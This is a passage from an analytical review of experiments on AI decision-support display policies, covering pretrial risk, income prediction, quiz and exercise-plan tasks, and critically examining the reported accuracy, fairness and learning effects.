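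There may be a simpler reason. The model never predicts 0%, so a participant who enters 0% for everyone is closer to the outcome than the model whenever the defendant does not violate the terms of release. Defendants do not violate the terms in 67.4% of cases, so this participant would beat the 62.5% achieved under the learned policy without learning anything about individual defendants. If the policy mostly showed predictions lower than participants' own, as its training label suggests, participants could have learned simply to guess lower. They would then match or beat the model more often, and the policy would advise them less often, even if their estimates of risk had not become much better.

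Participants never found out what happened to a defendant. Apart from the model's figures, they had only the warnings and whatever they inferred from the absence of advice to learn from. Under the learned policy, a participant who received no advice could reasonably take that as a sign that their first estimate was fine. They couldn't infer this when advice was shown at random, which may be why people learned less in that condition.

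This limits how far the later theory by Noti and colleagues applies. Their model assumes that the weight a person gives to a fact approaches its true value as the person keeps using it, but in the pretrial experiment, practice could mostly bring people closer to the risk model. Given their assumption, Noti and colleagues prove that the program choosing the facts can do as well as possible by showing the same set every time, even though the person is learning. The best set becomes more informative when later decisions count for more or when the person learns more efficiently.

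### Imitating the model

Advice brought the distribution of people's first estimates closer to the model's. Noti and Chen measured the difference using Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. It was 0.92 for people without advice, 0.47 under the learned policy and 0.32 under constant advice.

The clearest example is the estimate of 0%, which people without advice gave in 10.5% of their predictions. The share was 2.2% under constant advice and 11.0% under the learned policy. Noti and Chen regard the drop under constant advice as the loss of a human strength, because people's predictions of 0% had been more accurate than their average prediction. They suggest that learning to avoid 0% hurt the participants with constant advice.

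The evidence for that is thin. People presumably say 0% about defendants with clean records, and almost any sensible estimate does well on those. What matters is whether people beat the model on the same defendants, and Noti and Chen found that the answer depended on the score. Suppose someone replaces an estimate of 0% with 10%. If the true risk is *p*, the expected squared error changes by

(0.1 − *p*)² − *p*² = 0.01 − 0.2*p*,

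which is an improvement whenever *p* is above 5%. The model's figures, rounded to the nearest 10%, never came out at 0%, so it put every defendant's risk at roughly 5% or more. If it was right about that, people who stopped saying 0% became better at estimating risk.

Imitation is more worrying in judges, who may have information that the model lacks. If years of constant advice lead them to stop giving estimates that the model would never give, their first answers will carry less independent information, and a display policy will have less to compare the model with. The experiment can't measure the size of that loss, because its participants had almost no information that the model lacked.

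### Results for black and white defendants

Noti and Chen also compared error rates for black and white defendants, again counting an estimate above 30% as high-risk.

| | Constant advice | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate, black defendants | 45.6% | 31.9% |
| False positive rate, white defendants | 29.7% | 13.2% |
| False negative rate, black defendants | 38.6% | 49.8% |
| False negative rate, white defendants | 51.3% | 54.8% |

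Under the learned policy, participants wrongly flagged far fewer defendants, both black and white. They also missed more violators, but the increase was statistically significant only for black defendants. False positives became more unequal in relative terms. Among defendants who would not violate, black defendants were about 1.5 times as likely to be flagged as white defendants with constant advice, and about 2.4 times as likely with the learned policy.

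The table can also be used to measure how well participants told violators from non-violators, by subtracting the share of non-violators they flagged from the share of violators they flagged. This difference rises from 19 points with constant advice to 32 with the learned policy for white defendants, but only from 16 to 18 for black defendants. At this cut-off, then, most of the improvement was for white defendants. For black defendants, participants mainly made fewer errors of one kind and more of the other.

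Noti and Chen summarise the inequality in a measure called classification disparity:

P(no violation) × (FPR for black defendants − FPR for white defendants) + P(violation) × (FNR for white defendants − FNR for black defendants),

where FPR and FNR are the false positive and false negative rates. It takes the defendant's point of view, so a missed violation counts as a benefit to the person who goes unflagged. A positive value means that the errors favour white defendants. With the rates above and a violation rate of 32.6%, the learned policy gives

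0.674 × 0.187 + 0.326 × 0.050 = 0.142,

close to the reported 0.145, which comes from unrounded data. The reported figure is 0.152 for constant advice, 0.138 for perfect hindsight, 0.102 for random advice and 0.094 for no advice. The model on its own had the highest disparity of all, although it never saw race.

On this basis Noti and Chen conclude that the learned policy was better than constant advice on both accuracy and fairness. The difference in fairness is 0.007. The gap in false positives grew slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. The gap in false negatives shrank from 12.7 points to 5.0, but only because participants missed many more black violators, while missing no fewer white ones. Someone who cares about the victims of new offences would be unlikely to see that as an improvement. The low disparity without advice is not much of an achievement either, since unaided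 participants wrongly flagged more than half of all non-violators.

Missed violations rose mainly for black defendants because participants who always saw the advice had flagged 61% of black violators and 49% of white ones, so there were more correct flags to lose among black defendants. A policy that mostly shows figures lower than the participant's own will pull estimates below the 30% line for violators as well as non-violators.

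Comparing participants with the model suggests a further reason. Under the learned policy, participants' error rates for white defendants were about the same as the model's. For black defendants, they had fewer false positives and more false negatives than the model, so they flagged black defendants less often than it would have. This would be expected if the policy hid most figures above the participant's own. Those hidden figures would mainly concern people the model rated as high risk, and the model was harsher on black defendants. A participant who underestimated a black defendant's risk would therefore rarely see the higher figure. This is an inference, because Noti and Chen do not break the advice down by race and by whether it was above or below the participant's own figure.

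A preference for lenient advice is another possible explanation, but lenient advice was less persuasive relative to the number of disagreements. Grgić-Hlača and colleagues report a bias towards leniency because their participants switched to predicting no new offence 260 times and switched the other way only 130 times. But those participants had started out harsher than the model, so they had many more chances to switch towards leniency. After participants saw the model's answer, disagreements fell by 18% (from 1,149 to 939) when it predicted no new offence and by 26% (from 309 to 229) when it predicted one.

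In the 2023 experiment, participants with constant advice showed no general preference for leniency either, but they responded differently by race. Advice to raise an estimate had an influence of 0.35 for black defendants and 0.27 for white defendants. For advice to lower an estimate, the figures were 0.28 and 0.31, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Green and Chen's 2019 study had found racial bias in how people responded to the model in every condition. In the 2023 experiment, the racial difference in influence disappeared under the learned policy and perfect hindsight. This may be because participants followed the advice more closely, adopting nearly three-quarters of the figures they saw, which left less room to respond differently by race.

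## Income prediction: hiding the AI's answer when the person is more likely to be right

Ma and colleagues' display policy runs before the person answers. Unlike the pretrial policy, it has no initial prediction to work from, so it has to estimate how likely each person is to get each case right. They used the income task and showed participants five facts from each profile: age, years of education, occupation, marital status and weekly working hours.

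### Why not ask people how sure they are

The simplest way to estimate a person's correctness likelihood would be to ask how confident they are. Ma and colleagues decided against this after their small study found no relation between confidence and accuracy, and later evidence mostly supports them. In *As Confidence Aligns* (2025), 270 people made 40 income predictions alone and gave their confidence in each. People who were more confident on average were slightly more accurate, with a correlation of 0.17. The participants then made 40 predictions in which they saw an AI's answer and confidence after giving their own, followed by another 40 alone. The correlation was 0.06 in the second stage and 0.03 in the third, neither significantly different from zero.

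People's confidence moved towards the AI's, which averaged 80%, but their accuracy did not change. They were right 64% of the time without help, and 226 of the 270 were overconfident in the second stage. If a system shows its own confidence before asking for the user's, the user's answer may therefore partly reflect the confidence they were shown.

These correlations compare people with each other, but a display policy has to identify which cases a given person finds hard. Someone who is overconfident throughout can still be more confident in the answers they get right. Forty yes-or-no questions also measure a person's accuracy only to within about eight percentage points, which would weaken any correlation. The results are a good reason not to take stated confidence at face value, but they don't show that it is useless.

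### Imitating the person

Ma and colleagues start from the idea that people treat similar cases alike, so someone who does well on cases like this one will probably do well here too. The difficulty is that nobody has answered enough cases to have a track record near every new one. The system gets round this by building a rough imitation of the person and testing the imitation on cases with known answers. It takes four steps:

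1. The person judges 20 cases without advice and without finding out the right answers.
2. The system fits a decision tree to those 20 judgements. The tree is a series of questions about age, education and so on that ends in a prediction of what the person would answer, whatever the true income. The system then turns each path through the tree into a rule, such as "if older than 30 with more than 13 years of education, then above $50,000".
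3. The person edits the rules. They can add, change or delete them, and a button shows how many of their earlier answers contradict a rule.
4. For each new case, the system finds the 10 most similar cases in the AI's training data, applies the rules to them, and checks the results against the recorded incomes.

The third step uses a list of rules because people disliked the tree. In a pilot with 20 participants, seven of the ten who saw the tree said it didn't represent how they decided. One explained that they sometimes started from age and sometimes from education, whereas a tree always starts from the same question. When the edited rules don't cover a case, the system uses the original tree.

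Ma and colleagues checked the imitation on 30 online participants, who each judged another 20 cases without help. The automatic version predicted 77.5% of their answers and the edited version 80.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. A practical system might therefore do almost as well without the editing, which is probably the most laborious part for the user.

### From ten similar cases to a likelihood

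The system could simply count how many of the ten similar cases the rules get right, but some of those cases resemble the new one more than others. The formula therefore weights each by its distance from the new case:

likelihood = (1/10) × the sum over the ten cases of [*w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × 0.5], where *w* = 2 / (2 + *d*).

Here *c* is 1 if the rules give the right answer for the similar case and 0 if they don't, and *d* is its distance from the new case. An identical case has a weight of 1, while a very distant one has a weight near 0 and contributes about 0.5, the chance of guessing right. Ma and colleagues set the constant to 2 based on the median distance between pairs of cases in the training data.

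Suppose the rules get 8 of the 10 similar cases right and every distance is 2. Each weight is then 2 / (2 + 2) = 0.5. A case the rules get right contributes 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and a case they get wrong contributes 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The person's likelihood is

(8 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) / 10 = 0.65.

The system uses the AI's confidence as the likelihood that the AI is right. The AI is a logistic regression, a simple statistical model whose confidence tends to be well calibrated. If the AI's confidence in the new case is 0.6, the person's likelihood of 0.65 is higher, so the system hides the AI's answer. If the AI's confidence is 0.8, the system shows it.

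At a distance of 2, even ten right out of ten would give the person a score of only 0.75, so an AI with a confidence of 0.8 would always be rated more likely to be right. The ten cases should usually be much closer, because the system picks them from about 34,000. At a distance of 0.2, eight right out of ten gives the person 0.77.

Chance is a bigger problem. If the rules are right on 70% of cases of a certain kind, the number they get right in a sample of ten will typically be off by one or two, which moves the estimate by 10 to 20 percentage points. The AI's confidence in the experiment clustered around 0.6 and 0.8, so an error of that size can determine whether the person sees the AI's answer. Ma and colleagues chose ten as a compromise because a larger sample would include less similar cases, but with so many training cases, they could probably have used more.

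### How good the estimates were

Across the 30 participants, the average estimated likelihood of a participant being right had a correlation of 0.48 with their real accuracy on the last 20 cases. The relationship is clear, but with so few people the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from 0.15 to 0.72. The correlation is also little help in judging whether the system should hide the answer on a given case. If every estimate were ten points too high, the correlation would be the same, but the system would hide many answers it should show.

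More relevant is the success rate in cases where exactly one party was right: 76.4% for comparing the two likelihoods, against 66.7% for a cut-off on the AI's confidence. To see what this is worth, it helps to know how common such cases were. In the main experiment the AI was right on 70% of cases. People without AI help were right on 72.1% overall, and on about 80% of the cases the AI got right. Together these figures imply roughly the following shares of all cases:

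| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Person right | 56% | 16% |
| Person wrong | 14% | 14% |

In about 30% of cases, either the person or the AI was right, but not both. Picking the right one 9.7 percentage points more often in those cases would raise overall accuracy by at most about 2.9 points (0.30 × 9.7), and only if people always ended up with the chosen party's answer. Modelling the person therefore could not have improved accuracy much beyond what a cut-off on the AI's confidence achieved in this task. Ma and colleagues likewise attribute their modest gains to how rarely only one party was right.

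### Hiding, reordering and displaying

The main experiment had 289 valid participants, all living in the United States and with at least a bachelor's degree. Everyone judged 20 cases alone, edited their rules and then judged 20 more in one of five conditions:

- *No AI*: participants decided alone.
- *AI confidence*: they saw the AI's answer and its confidence.
- *Both likelihoods*: they saw the AI's answer, two gauges with the estimated likelihoods, and a sentence naming the party more likely to be right.
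- *Changed order*: if the person's likelihood was higher, they had to answer before seeing the AI's answer, and could then revise. If the AI's was higher, they saw its answer straight away.
- *Selective display*: they always saw an explanation of the AI's prediction, but saw the prediction itself only if the AI's likelihood was higher.

People tend to rely more on an answer they see first, so showing the AI's answer first is useful when it is probably right. When the person is probably right, it is more useful to have them commit to an answer first, because this makes them think for themselves. Unlike selective display, this design always shows the AI's answer eventually.

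| Condition | Participants | Final accuracy | *p*-value against AI confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 59 | 72.1% | |
| AI confidence | 59 | 72.0% | |
| Selective display | 56 | 75.4% | .078 |
| Both likelihoods | 59 | 75.8% | .078 |
| Changed order | 56 | 76.7% | .027 |

Only the changed order did significantly better than showing the AI's confidence at the .05 level. The results for the other two designs are suggestive. Selective display raised the average from about 14.4 right answers out of 20 to 15.1.

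Ma and colleagues say all three designs achieved complementary performance, because their averages were above both the AI's 70% and the unaided group's 72.1%. They report no significance test against the unaided group. Based on their averages and standard deviations, the changed order beat the unaided group by about 2.5 standard errors, which is probably a real advantage. Selective display beat it by about 1.9 standard errors, which could still be chance. The three designs scored too close together to rank.

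It is also worth asking how well the system would have done without leaving the decision to anyone. If it had simply taken the answer of whichever party had the higher likelihood, the table of shares above implies a score of about

56 + 0.764 × 30 = 79%.

This estimate is rough because it combines figures from two groups of participants, but it suggests that even the best design lost two or three points because people didn't always follow the comparison.

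### Where the gain came from

The improvement came from cases where the AI was wrong. In those cases, participants agreed with the AI significantly less often under selective display (*p* < .001) and the changed order (*p* = .017) than when they saw its confidence. When the AI was right, agreement under these designs did not differ significantly from agreement when participants saw its confidence.

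Ma and colleagues picked the 20 cases so that the AI's confidence was below 0.7 in half of them, and they break the results down accordingly. Compared with AI confidence, people with selective display did as follows:

| AI's confidence | AI's answer | Number of cases | Accuracy with selective display |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Right | 8 | No significant difference |
| Low | Right | 6 | Lower (*p* = .032) |
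| Low | Wrong | 4 | Higher (*p* < .001) |
| High | Wrong | 2 | Higher (*p* = .056) |

We would expect the same pattern as in the first three rows from a much simpler policy that hides the answer whenever the AI's confidence is low. That policy would help on the four cases where the AI had low confidence and was wrong, and hurt on the six where it had low confidence and was right. The experiment didn't test it, because the AI-confidence group saw every answer along with the confidence score. So the experiment shows, at best, that hiding some answers helps, but not how much of the benefit came from modelling the person. The evidence for the modelling is the validation study with 30 people and the last row of the table, based on two income profiles, where a confidence cut-off would have shown the wrong answer.

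The small number of cases also matters for the main result. Every participant judged the same 20 profiles, and the AI was wrong on only six of them. The *p*-values account for chance in which people took part but not in which profiles they saw. A different six AI errors might have given a noticeably different result.

### What hiding the answer cost

Selective display did worst when the system judged the person more likely to be right but the AI was right. Accuracy in these cases was significantly lower than with both likelihoods shown (*p* < .05) or the order changed (*p* < .01), because people who would have got the case wrong never saw the AI's answer. When the system judged the person more likely to be right and the AI was wrong, selective display did significantly better than showing both likelihoods. Across all cases, these effects roughly cancelled out, so the three designs had similar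 scores.

The changed order may offer a better compromise. People who had already committed to an answer mostly kept it when the AI disagreed, so wrong advice did less harm, and anyone who was unsure could still use the right advice. However, participants rated both this design and the display of both likelihoods as significantly more complex than AI confidence. They did not rate selective display as significantly more complex.

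Ma and colleagues also worry that people who often can't see the AI's answer will grow sceptical and ignore it when it does appear, which would be the reverse of Noti and Chen's scarcity effect. There are some signs of this. When the AI was more likely to be right and its answer was shown, participants agreed with it least under selective display. In the written comments, 35 of the 56 participants said that missing recommendations made them think independently.

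None of this is strong evidence. In the cases where the AI was more likely to be right, accuracy did not differ significantly between the three designs, and neither did participants' ratings of their trust in the AI. Ma and colleagues also cite the lower accuracy on the six cases where the AI was unsure but right, but the system was most likely to hide its answer in those cases, and people can't follow advice they don't see. The design was also supposed to encourage independent thinking. One participant described the opposite problem, saying they tended to default to the AI's answer when it was visible.

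### The explanation that stayed on the screen

When Ma and colleagues hid the AI's answer, they still showed its explanation so that people would have some help. The explanation came from LIME, a widely used method that estimates how much each fact contributed to a prediction. They cite an experiment by Gajos and Mamykina in which people thought harder when they saw an AI's explanation without its recommendation.

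This may have revealed the AI's answer. If the screen showed which facts pointed towards a high income and which towards a low one, a participant could have weighed up the five facts and guessed the AI's prediction. The published description of the design does not specify whether the explanation showed these directions.

The results suggest that most people did not work out the hidden answer, because hiding it lowered accuracy where the answer was right and raised accuracy where it was wrong. Hiding it should have made little difference if they had worked it out. One participant wrote that the AI "didn't tell me any answers". Some participants may still have worked it out, in which case hiding everything would have made both effects larger.

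The explanation also complicates the comparison with the AI confidence group, which saw no explanation. Part of the difference between the two groups may come from the explanation rather than the hidden answers. A group that always saw both the explanation and the answer would have separated these two effects.

### Beyond this task

Ma and colleagues' choice of cases favoured selective display. A pilot had found that unaided people were right about 70% of the time, so they selected cases on which the AI was also right 70% of the time. An organisation that installs an AI can't choose its cases to make the two equally accurate, and if one is much more accurate than the other, comparing their likelihoods of being right on each case adds little.

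The method for imitating the person also depends on the task. Rules about age and education are easy to write down, but a radiologist or someone judging the tone of a text would struggle to write a similar list. Even in the income task, some participants decided by intuition. The participants were lay people with a 50-cent bonus at stake, and Ma and colleagues say it is unknown whether the method can capture how experts decide.

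The system built its model of each person from the first 20 cases and never updated it. That was reasonable because each person then decided only 20 more cases, without feedback. Over months of use, people would learn from outcomes or pick up habits from the AI, as participants in the pretrial experiment seem to have done within 50 defendants. The original rules would then no longer describe how they decide. Policies that keep learning about the person are meant to solve this problem.

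### Giving people the comparison or better judgement

Hiding the AI's answer is unnecessary if people can be persuaded to rely on whichever party is more likely to be right. The group that saw both likelihoods tested this. Of its 59 members, 19 reported following the party with the higher likelihood, 15 said they ignored the likelihoods, and 14 doubted that the system could estimate their ability.

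Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, tried a similar display for meal choices in diabetes. Eighteen people answered 20 questions alone, then with the AI's answer, and then with confidence levels for both the AI and themselves. Their accuracy improved significantly, though their trust in the AI did not. They answered each question three times, so reconsidering their answers may explain some of the improvement.

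The same experiment shows how much hiding answers could achieve. Across all 108 participants, who saw six different kinds of support, the AI was wrong in 203 cases that people had answered correctly on their own. In 94 of those cases, they switched to a wrong answer after seeing the AI's. A perfect display policy would have prevented those 94 errors, about 4% of the 2,160 answers. But hiding answers would not have helped in the 281 cases where people kept a wrong answer even though the AI was right.

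*Are You Really Sure?* (2024), by Ma's group, studied people's confidence itself. In its first experiment, with 94 people, those whose confidence matched their accuracy poorly tended to show more under-reliance on the AI (a correlation of 0.40) and more over-reliance (0.34). These correlations partly come from how the measures are defined, since someone who is often wrong and always sure will score badly on all three measures.

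The group then tested a remedy on 117 people. About half of them first practised on 20 cases, learning after each whether they had been right and whether they had been overconfident or underconfident. Everyone then worked with an AI that was right 75% of the time. Those who had practised made more accurate final decisions than the others and rejected less of the AI's correct advice. Over-reliance did not change significantly.

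Most of the benefit seems to have come from people getting better at the task. After the practice, their own first answers were right 78% of the time, already more often than the AI's, and seeing the AI's answers added no significant improvement. They were also not significantly more accurate in the cases where they had first disagreed with the AI, which is where knowing whom to trust should matter most. They did more often follow whichever was more confident, themselves or the AI. This helped when the AI's confidence was a reliable sign of whether it was right, but led to more errors when the AI was wrong with high confidence or right with low confidence. Practice with feedback looks worthwhile where the right answers are available, but on this evidence it does not replace a display policy.

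*The Impact and Feasibility of Self-Confidence Shaping for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2025) goes further and proposes influencing people's self-confidence to reduce both over-reliance and under-reliance on the AI. This raises a question about consent, because a system could do this by making people feel less sure than they have reason to be.

Another option is to leave the AI's answer visible and choose what appears beside it. In *From Text to Trust*, Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 write a short argument for the AI's answer from each fact in a profile, such as a person's education. Showing people all the arguments, or a random sequence of them, did not significantly improve their decisions. The researchers then trained a model on people's reactions to the arguments and used it to choose which ones to show. With this selection, people made significantly more accurate decisions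 and relied less on wrong advice, in both income and recidivism prediction. It is surprising that they relied less on wrong advice, because every argument supported the AI's answer. Perhaps a weak argument for a wrong answer makes people doubt the answer more than no argument does.

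## Policies that adapt to the individual decision-maker

The display policies in the recidivism and income experiments finished learning before they were used. Noti and Chen trained theirs on other people's predictions, and Ma and colleagues stopped updating their model of each person after 20 cases. A policy can also learn while the person works. After each decision, the program records what help the person received and whether their answer was right, then uses this record to choose what to show next.

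Bhatt, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies*, built Modiste, a system that adapts to each user, starting with no information about them. Two other systems learn their rules from other people but respond to the current user. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, chose how much help to give people picking exercise plans based partly on a running record of each person's accuracy. Li and colleagues built a system that chooses which notes by GPT-4 to show beside an AI's answer, based on how the person has reacted to the notes so far.

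Researchers describe such a policy by its state (the information available when it selects an action), its actions (what it can show) and its reward (the result it is designed to increase).

| | Modiste | Exercise plans | GPT-4's notes |
|---|---|---|---|
| State | The current case and the person's results on earlier ones | The question's subject, whether the AI is right, and three facts about the person | The case, the AI's answer and the person's reactions to notes so far |
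| Actions | No help, the AI's answer or, for images, other people's votes | No help, an explanation only, the AI's answer with an explanation, or both on request | Any note not yet shown, or no more notes |
| Reward | A right answer now | A right answer now, a right answer later without help, or a mix | A higher chance that the person chooses a target answer |
| Training data from other people | None | 142 people, 24 decisions each | 85 people, 15 decisions each, plus a pilot |
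| Decisions needed from the user first | 25 | 6 or 9 | None |

### Learning from one person's results

Modiste estimates how often the person makes mistakes on cases like the current one with each kind of help, then picks the kind with the lowest estimated error rate. The more successful of its two versions looks up the eight most similar cases that the person has already answered. Suppose the person saw the AI's answer on five of them and made one mistake, and worked alone on the other three and made two. The estimated error rates are 20% with the AI's answer and 67% without it, so Modiste shows the answer.

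Modiste starts with no earlier cases to look up, so it chooses at random for the first 25 decisions. After that, it still chooses at random one time in ten. It also needs the right answer immediately after each decision. This is easy to provide in a quiz, but a court may wait months to learn whether a defendant has broken the terms of release.

Modiste makes random choices because it can only learn how someone does without advice by withholding it. Suppose records from other users suggest that a person will get 75% of biology questions right when shown the AI's answer. How the person does alone is unknown, but they are equally likely to be strong at biology and right 90% of the time, or weak and right 50% of the time. Their expected accuracy alone is therefore 70%, so showing the answer looks better. But a policy that always shows it will never collect the data needed to tell whether this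 person is strong at biology and would do better without it.

Hiding the answer for ten questions would cost 10 × (0.75 − 0.70) = 0.5 right answers on average. Suppose the policy then goes on hiding it if the person got at least eight of the ten right. A strong biologist passes this test 93% of the time and a weak one 5.5% of the time. The expected gain on each later question is

0.5 × 0.93 × 0.15 − 0.5 × 0.055 × 0.25 = 0.063.

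The trial's gains therefore offset its losses after eight more questions. If the person answers 60 biology questions in total, the trial adds about 2.6 right answers. If they answer only 15, it loses about 0.2. A trial of three questions, with the AI's answer hidden afterwards only if all three were right, would do better over 15 questions but would add only about 0.3.

### Whether personalising paid

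Bhatt and colleagues tested Modiste on two tasks. In one, 30 people sorted 100 small pictures into five kinds of animal. The researchers distorted every picture except those of birds, so people needed help with the rest. The AI was right about deer and cats and wrong about everything else, while votes from about 50 earlier viewers helped with horses and frogs. Over the last ten pictures, people using the better version of Modiste made significantly fewer errors than people with any fixed kind of help. They also did better than people with a single policy that combined the policies learned for ten earlier users.

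This is weaker evidence for personalisation than it seems, because the design made the same help best for everyone. Users needed no help with birds, the AI for deer and cats, and the votes for horses and frogs. A single policy for all users could have matched Modiste if it had learned those three rules. The result does show that a program can learn a good policy from one person within 100 decisions, though only five people used each version.

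The other task was a better test because people's knowledge actually differed. Fifty people answered 60 multiple-choice questions, 15 on each of four topics. The AI, an early language model from OpenAI, was right on 29% of the questions in elementary mathematics and 87% to 91% in biology, computer science and American foreign policy. Both versions of Modiste beat having people work alone, but neither beat always showing them the AI's answer.

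Bhatt and colleagues again scored only the last ten decisions, which leaves out any accuracy lost to the random choices at the start. Most users did best when the AI's answer was always visible, but Modiste would have hidden it from them on about half of the first 25 questions. Over the whole session, these users would probably have done better with a fixed policy of always showing the answer. The biology example suggests that there was little to gain because, with 15 questions per topic, few were left on which to use what the policy had learned.

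Personalisation may still help people whom a fixed policy serves badly. Results varied less from person to person with Modiste than with the fixed policies, although ten people per group is too few to be confident about that. The researchers also simulated users from real users' answers. For simulated quiz-takers who needed the AI on only some topics, the error rate was 12 percentage points above the best achievable when the AI's answer was always shown, and 5 points above it with Modiste.

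Evidence from a much larger system also favours simple policies. *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students* (2025) compares policies that choose feedback for each student with policies that give everyone the same feedback. A shared policy may produce similar results, and an algorithm may find it faster. A school or hospital could therefore start with the best shared policy and personalise only where users clearly differ.

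A system can adapt to a person by measuring a single trait instead of learning a whole policy. Swaroop, Buçinca and colleagues (2025), in *Personalising AI assistance based on overreliance rate in AI-assisted decision making*, asked people to solve logic puzzles about treating sick aliens and deliberately gave each person wrong AI advice on a few of them. Two such puzzles were enough to predict, with over 90% accuracy, whether a person would be in the half of participants who over-relied more on the AI.

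The researchers then decided when to show each person the AI's recommendation based on whether that person over-relied on it. People who over-rely do better if they don't see the recommendation when the AI is uncertain, whereas others can check it and still benefit from it. The personalised policy raised accuracy among people who over-relied, but all the policies did about equally well for the rest. The test for over-reliance takes only two decisions per person, but in a hospital the deliberately wrong advice would have to be given in practice cases rather than real ones.

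### Adjusting help with a rule learned from others

In Buçinca and colleagues' study, participants chose which of two sets of exercises better suited a fictional person, given that person's health and goals. The policy took account of each participant's score on a short test at the start, their accuracy so far on questions about the same subject, and their "need for cognition", meaning how much they enjoy hard thinking. Its rules stayed fixed during the session, but the help it gave could change as a participant's accuracy rose or fell.

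The subject input had four values, such as safety and fitness goals, and each of the other inputs had two, which makes 64 possible states. The researchers first gave 142 people varied help and recorded their 3,408 decisions. They then used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method, to estimate the long-run reward of each action in each state. For the policy that aimed only at immediate accuracy, this amounts to finding which kind of help led to the most right answers in each state. With four possible actions, there were about 13 decisions for each combination of state and action. An accuracy figure based on 13 answers is typically off by about 13 percentage points, so many of the policy's finer distinctions could be noise.

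The researchers tested the accuracy policy on 316 people and then on 964. In both experiments, people helped by the policy did significantly better than people who always saw the AI's answer with an explanation. In the larger experiment, they also did better than people who always saw only an explanation and people who got a random mix of help. In the first experiment, participants with a high need for cognition were right 75% of the time with the policy, compared with 59% for people alone and 71% for the AI. In the second, participants with a low need for cognition were right 77% of the time with the policy, compared with 73% for the AI.

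However, the policy's input included whether the AI was right. The researchers included this in the state as a simplification and acknowledge that it is unrealistic. AlphaGalileo's *AI Recommendations*, the university's announcement of the published work, describes this input as the AI's confidence, which would be available to a real system but is much less informative. The policy's main pattern was to withhold help when the AI was wrong, so the experiments resemble Noti and Chen's perfect-hindsight condition more than a test of a deployable policy.

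Even so, participants fell well short of what this knowledge made possible. If those in the first experiment had accepted the AI's answer whenever it was right, and done as well as unaided people on the rest, they would have scored about

71.4 + 0.59 × 28.6 = 88%.

They scored 75%, so they either rejected good advice or didn't get enough of it.

The experiments also don't show that facts about the person mattered for accuracy. The policies for people with high and low need for cognition did not differ significantly when accuracy was the goal. No group used a policy based on whether the AI was right but not on facts about the person, and such a policy might have done just as well.

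### Choosing what to show beside the AI's answer

Li and colleagues' system always shows the AI's recommendation and chooses only which notes appear beside it, each about one fact in the profile. It first predicts how people would answer without help. It then combines that prediction with the AI's answer to get a target, and picks notes that should move the person towards that target.

To do this it needs a model of how notes change people's minds. Li and colleagues trained one on 45 people predicting incomes and 40 predicting recidivism, who saw notes in random order and marked whether they agreed with each. The model represents a person's current leaning as a set of hidden numbers and updates them after each reaction. The reward for a note is

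log(chance of the target answer after the note / chance before it).

If a note is expected to raise the chance from 50% to 60%, its reward is log(0.6 / 0.5) = 0.18. The system also accounts for the rewards of later notes, and it stops when no remaining sequence of notes has a positive total reward.

In the main experiment, 447 people predicted incomes and 397 predicted recidivism, with 15 cases each. For income, people with the chosen notes were significantly more accurate than those who saw the AI's answer without notes, but Li and colleagues report no significant advantage over showing every note. For recidivism, people with the chosen notes were significantly more accurate than those who saw every note, but not significantly more accurate than those who saw none. The system therefore did not clearly beat the best fixed policy in either task. But the best fixed policy may differ between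 tasks, and an organisation might not know in advance which to use.

People also saw fewer notes when the notes were chosen, about three per income profile compared with nearly five when the notes came in random order. To check whether seeing fewer notes alone explained the gain in accuracy, Li and colleagues ran another experiment in which each group saw about the same number. The chosen notes still led to more accurate decisions.

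The notes could reduce reliance on wrong advice because many of them counted against the AI's answer, even though GPT-4 was told to justify it. When the AI predicted a high income, for instance, GPT-4 might write that being divorced makes a high income less likely. In the income task, 64% of the chosen notes supported the AI when its answer matched the target, compared with only 11% when it didn't. This makes the method powerful but easy to abuse. Li and colleagues warn that someone who controlled the target could use the notes to push judges towards harsher decisions about particular groups.

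The model describes an average person, so the system adapts to reactions within a case but does not learn which users are better at the task. Li and colleagues found similar benefits across people of different backgrounds, which is some reason to think a model of the average person is good enough here.

### Rewarding learning as well as accuracy

The help that produces the best decision today may not be the help that teaches people most. Buçinca and colleagues put both goals into the reward:

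reward = (1 − λ) × (right answer now) + λ × (right answer on a later test without help).

The policy optimizes only for the current decision at λ = 0 and only for learning at λ = 1. To work out which help had taught people something, the researchers credited a person's later test result on each subject to the help they had received on that subject. Each later test in the training data had only one question per subject, so a lucky guess could make useless help look instructive.

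The learning policy did little to improve learning. In the first experiment, people with a low need for cognition did better on the final test after the learning policy than after the accuracy policy. But they did no better than people who had always seen the AI's answer with an explanation, and in the larger experiment the type of policy made no significant difference to learning. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that the larger experiment gave people too little chance to learn, since they had help on 15 questions rather than 21. A policy with λ = 0.5 did about as well as the accuracy policy on immediate accuracy, which suggests that aiming for both accuracy and learning need not reduce accuracy much. This result is weak evidence about learning, because none of the policies clearly improved it.

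The learning policy withheld help less often than the accuracy policy did, even though withholding help might make people practise. The explanations contained true facts about exercise even when the AI's recommendation was wrong, so people could learn from them either way. Among people with a low need for cognition, those who always got only an explanation learned more than those who also saw the recommendation. They also followed the AI's mistakes more often, which suggests that a misleading explanation can persuade people who think about it carefully.

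The theoretical work by Noti and colleagues shows when it is worth accepting worse decisions now. In their example of a doctor who greatly overrates the most informative of three tests, showing all three instead of only the other two adds 0.16 to the error on the first patient but saves 0.09 on every later one. Suppose each patient counts δ times as much as the one before. Teaching is then worthwhile if

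0.09 × δ / (1 − δ) > 0.16,

which holds when δ is above 0.64. A hospital that cares almost as much about next year's patients as today's should therefore teach, but in an emergency it may be better to work with what the doctor already knows. The example assumes that the doctor learns the test's true meaning after one use. Slower learning would raise the threshold.

### When the policy goes out of date

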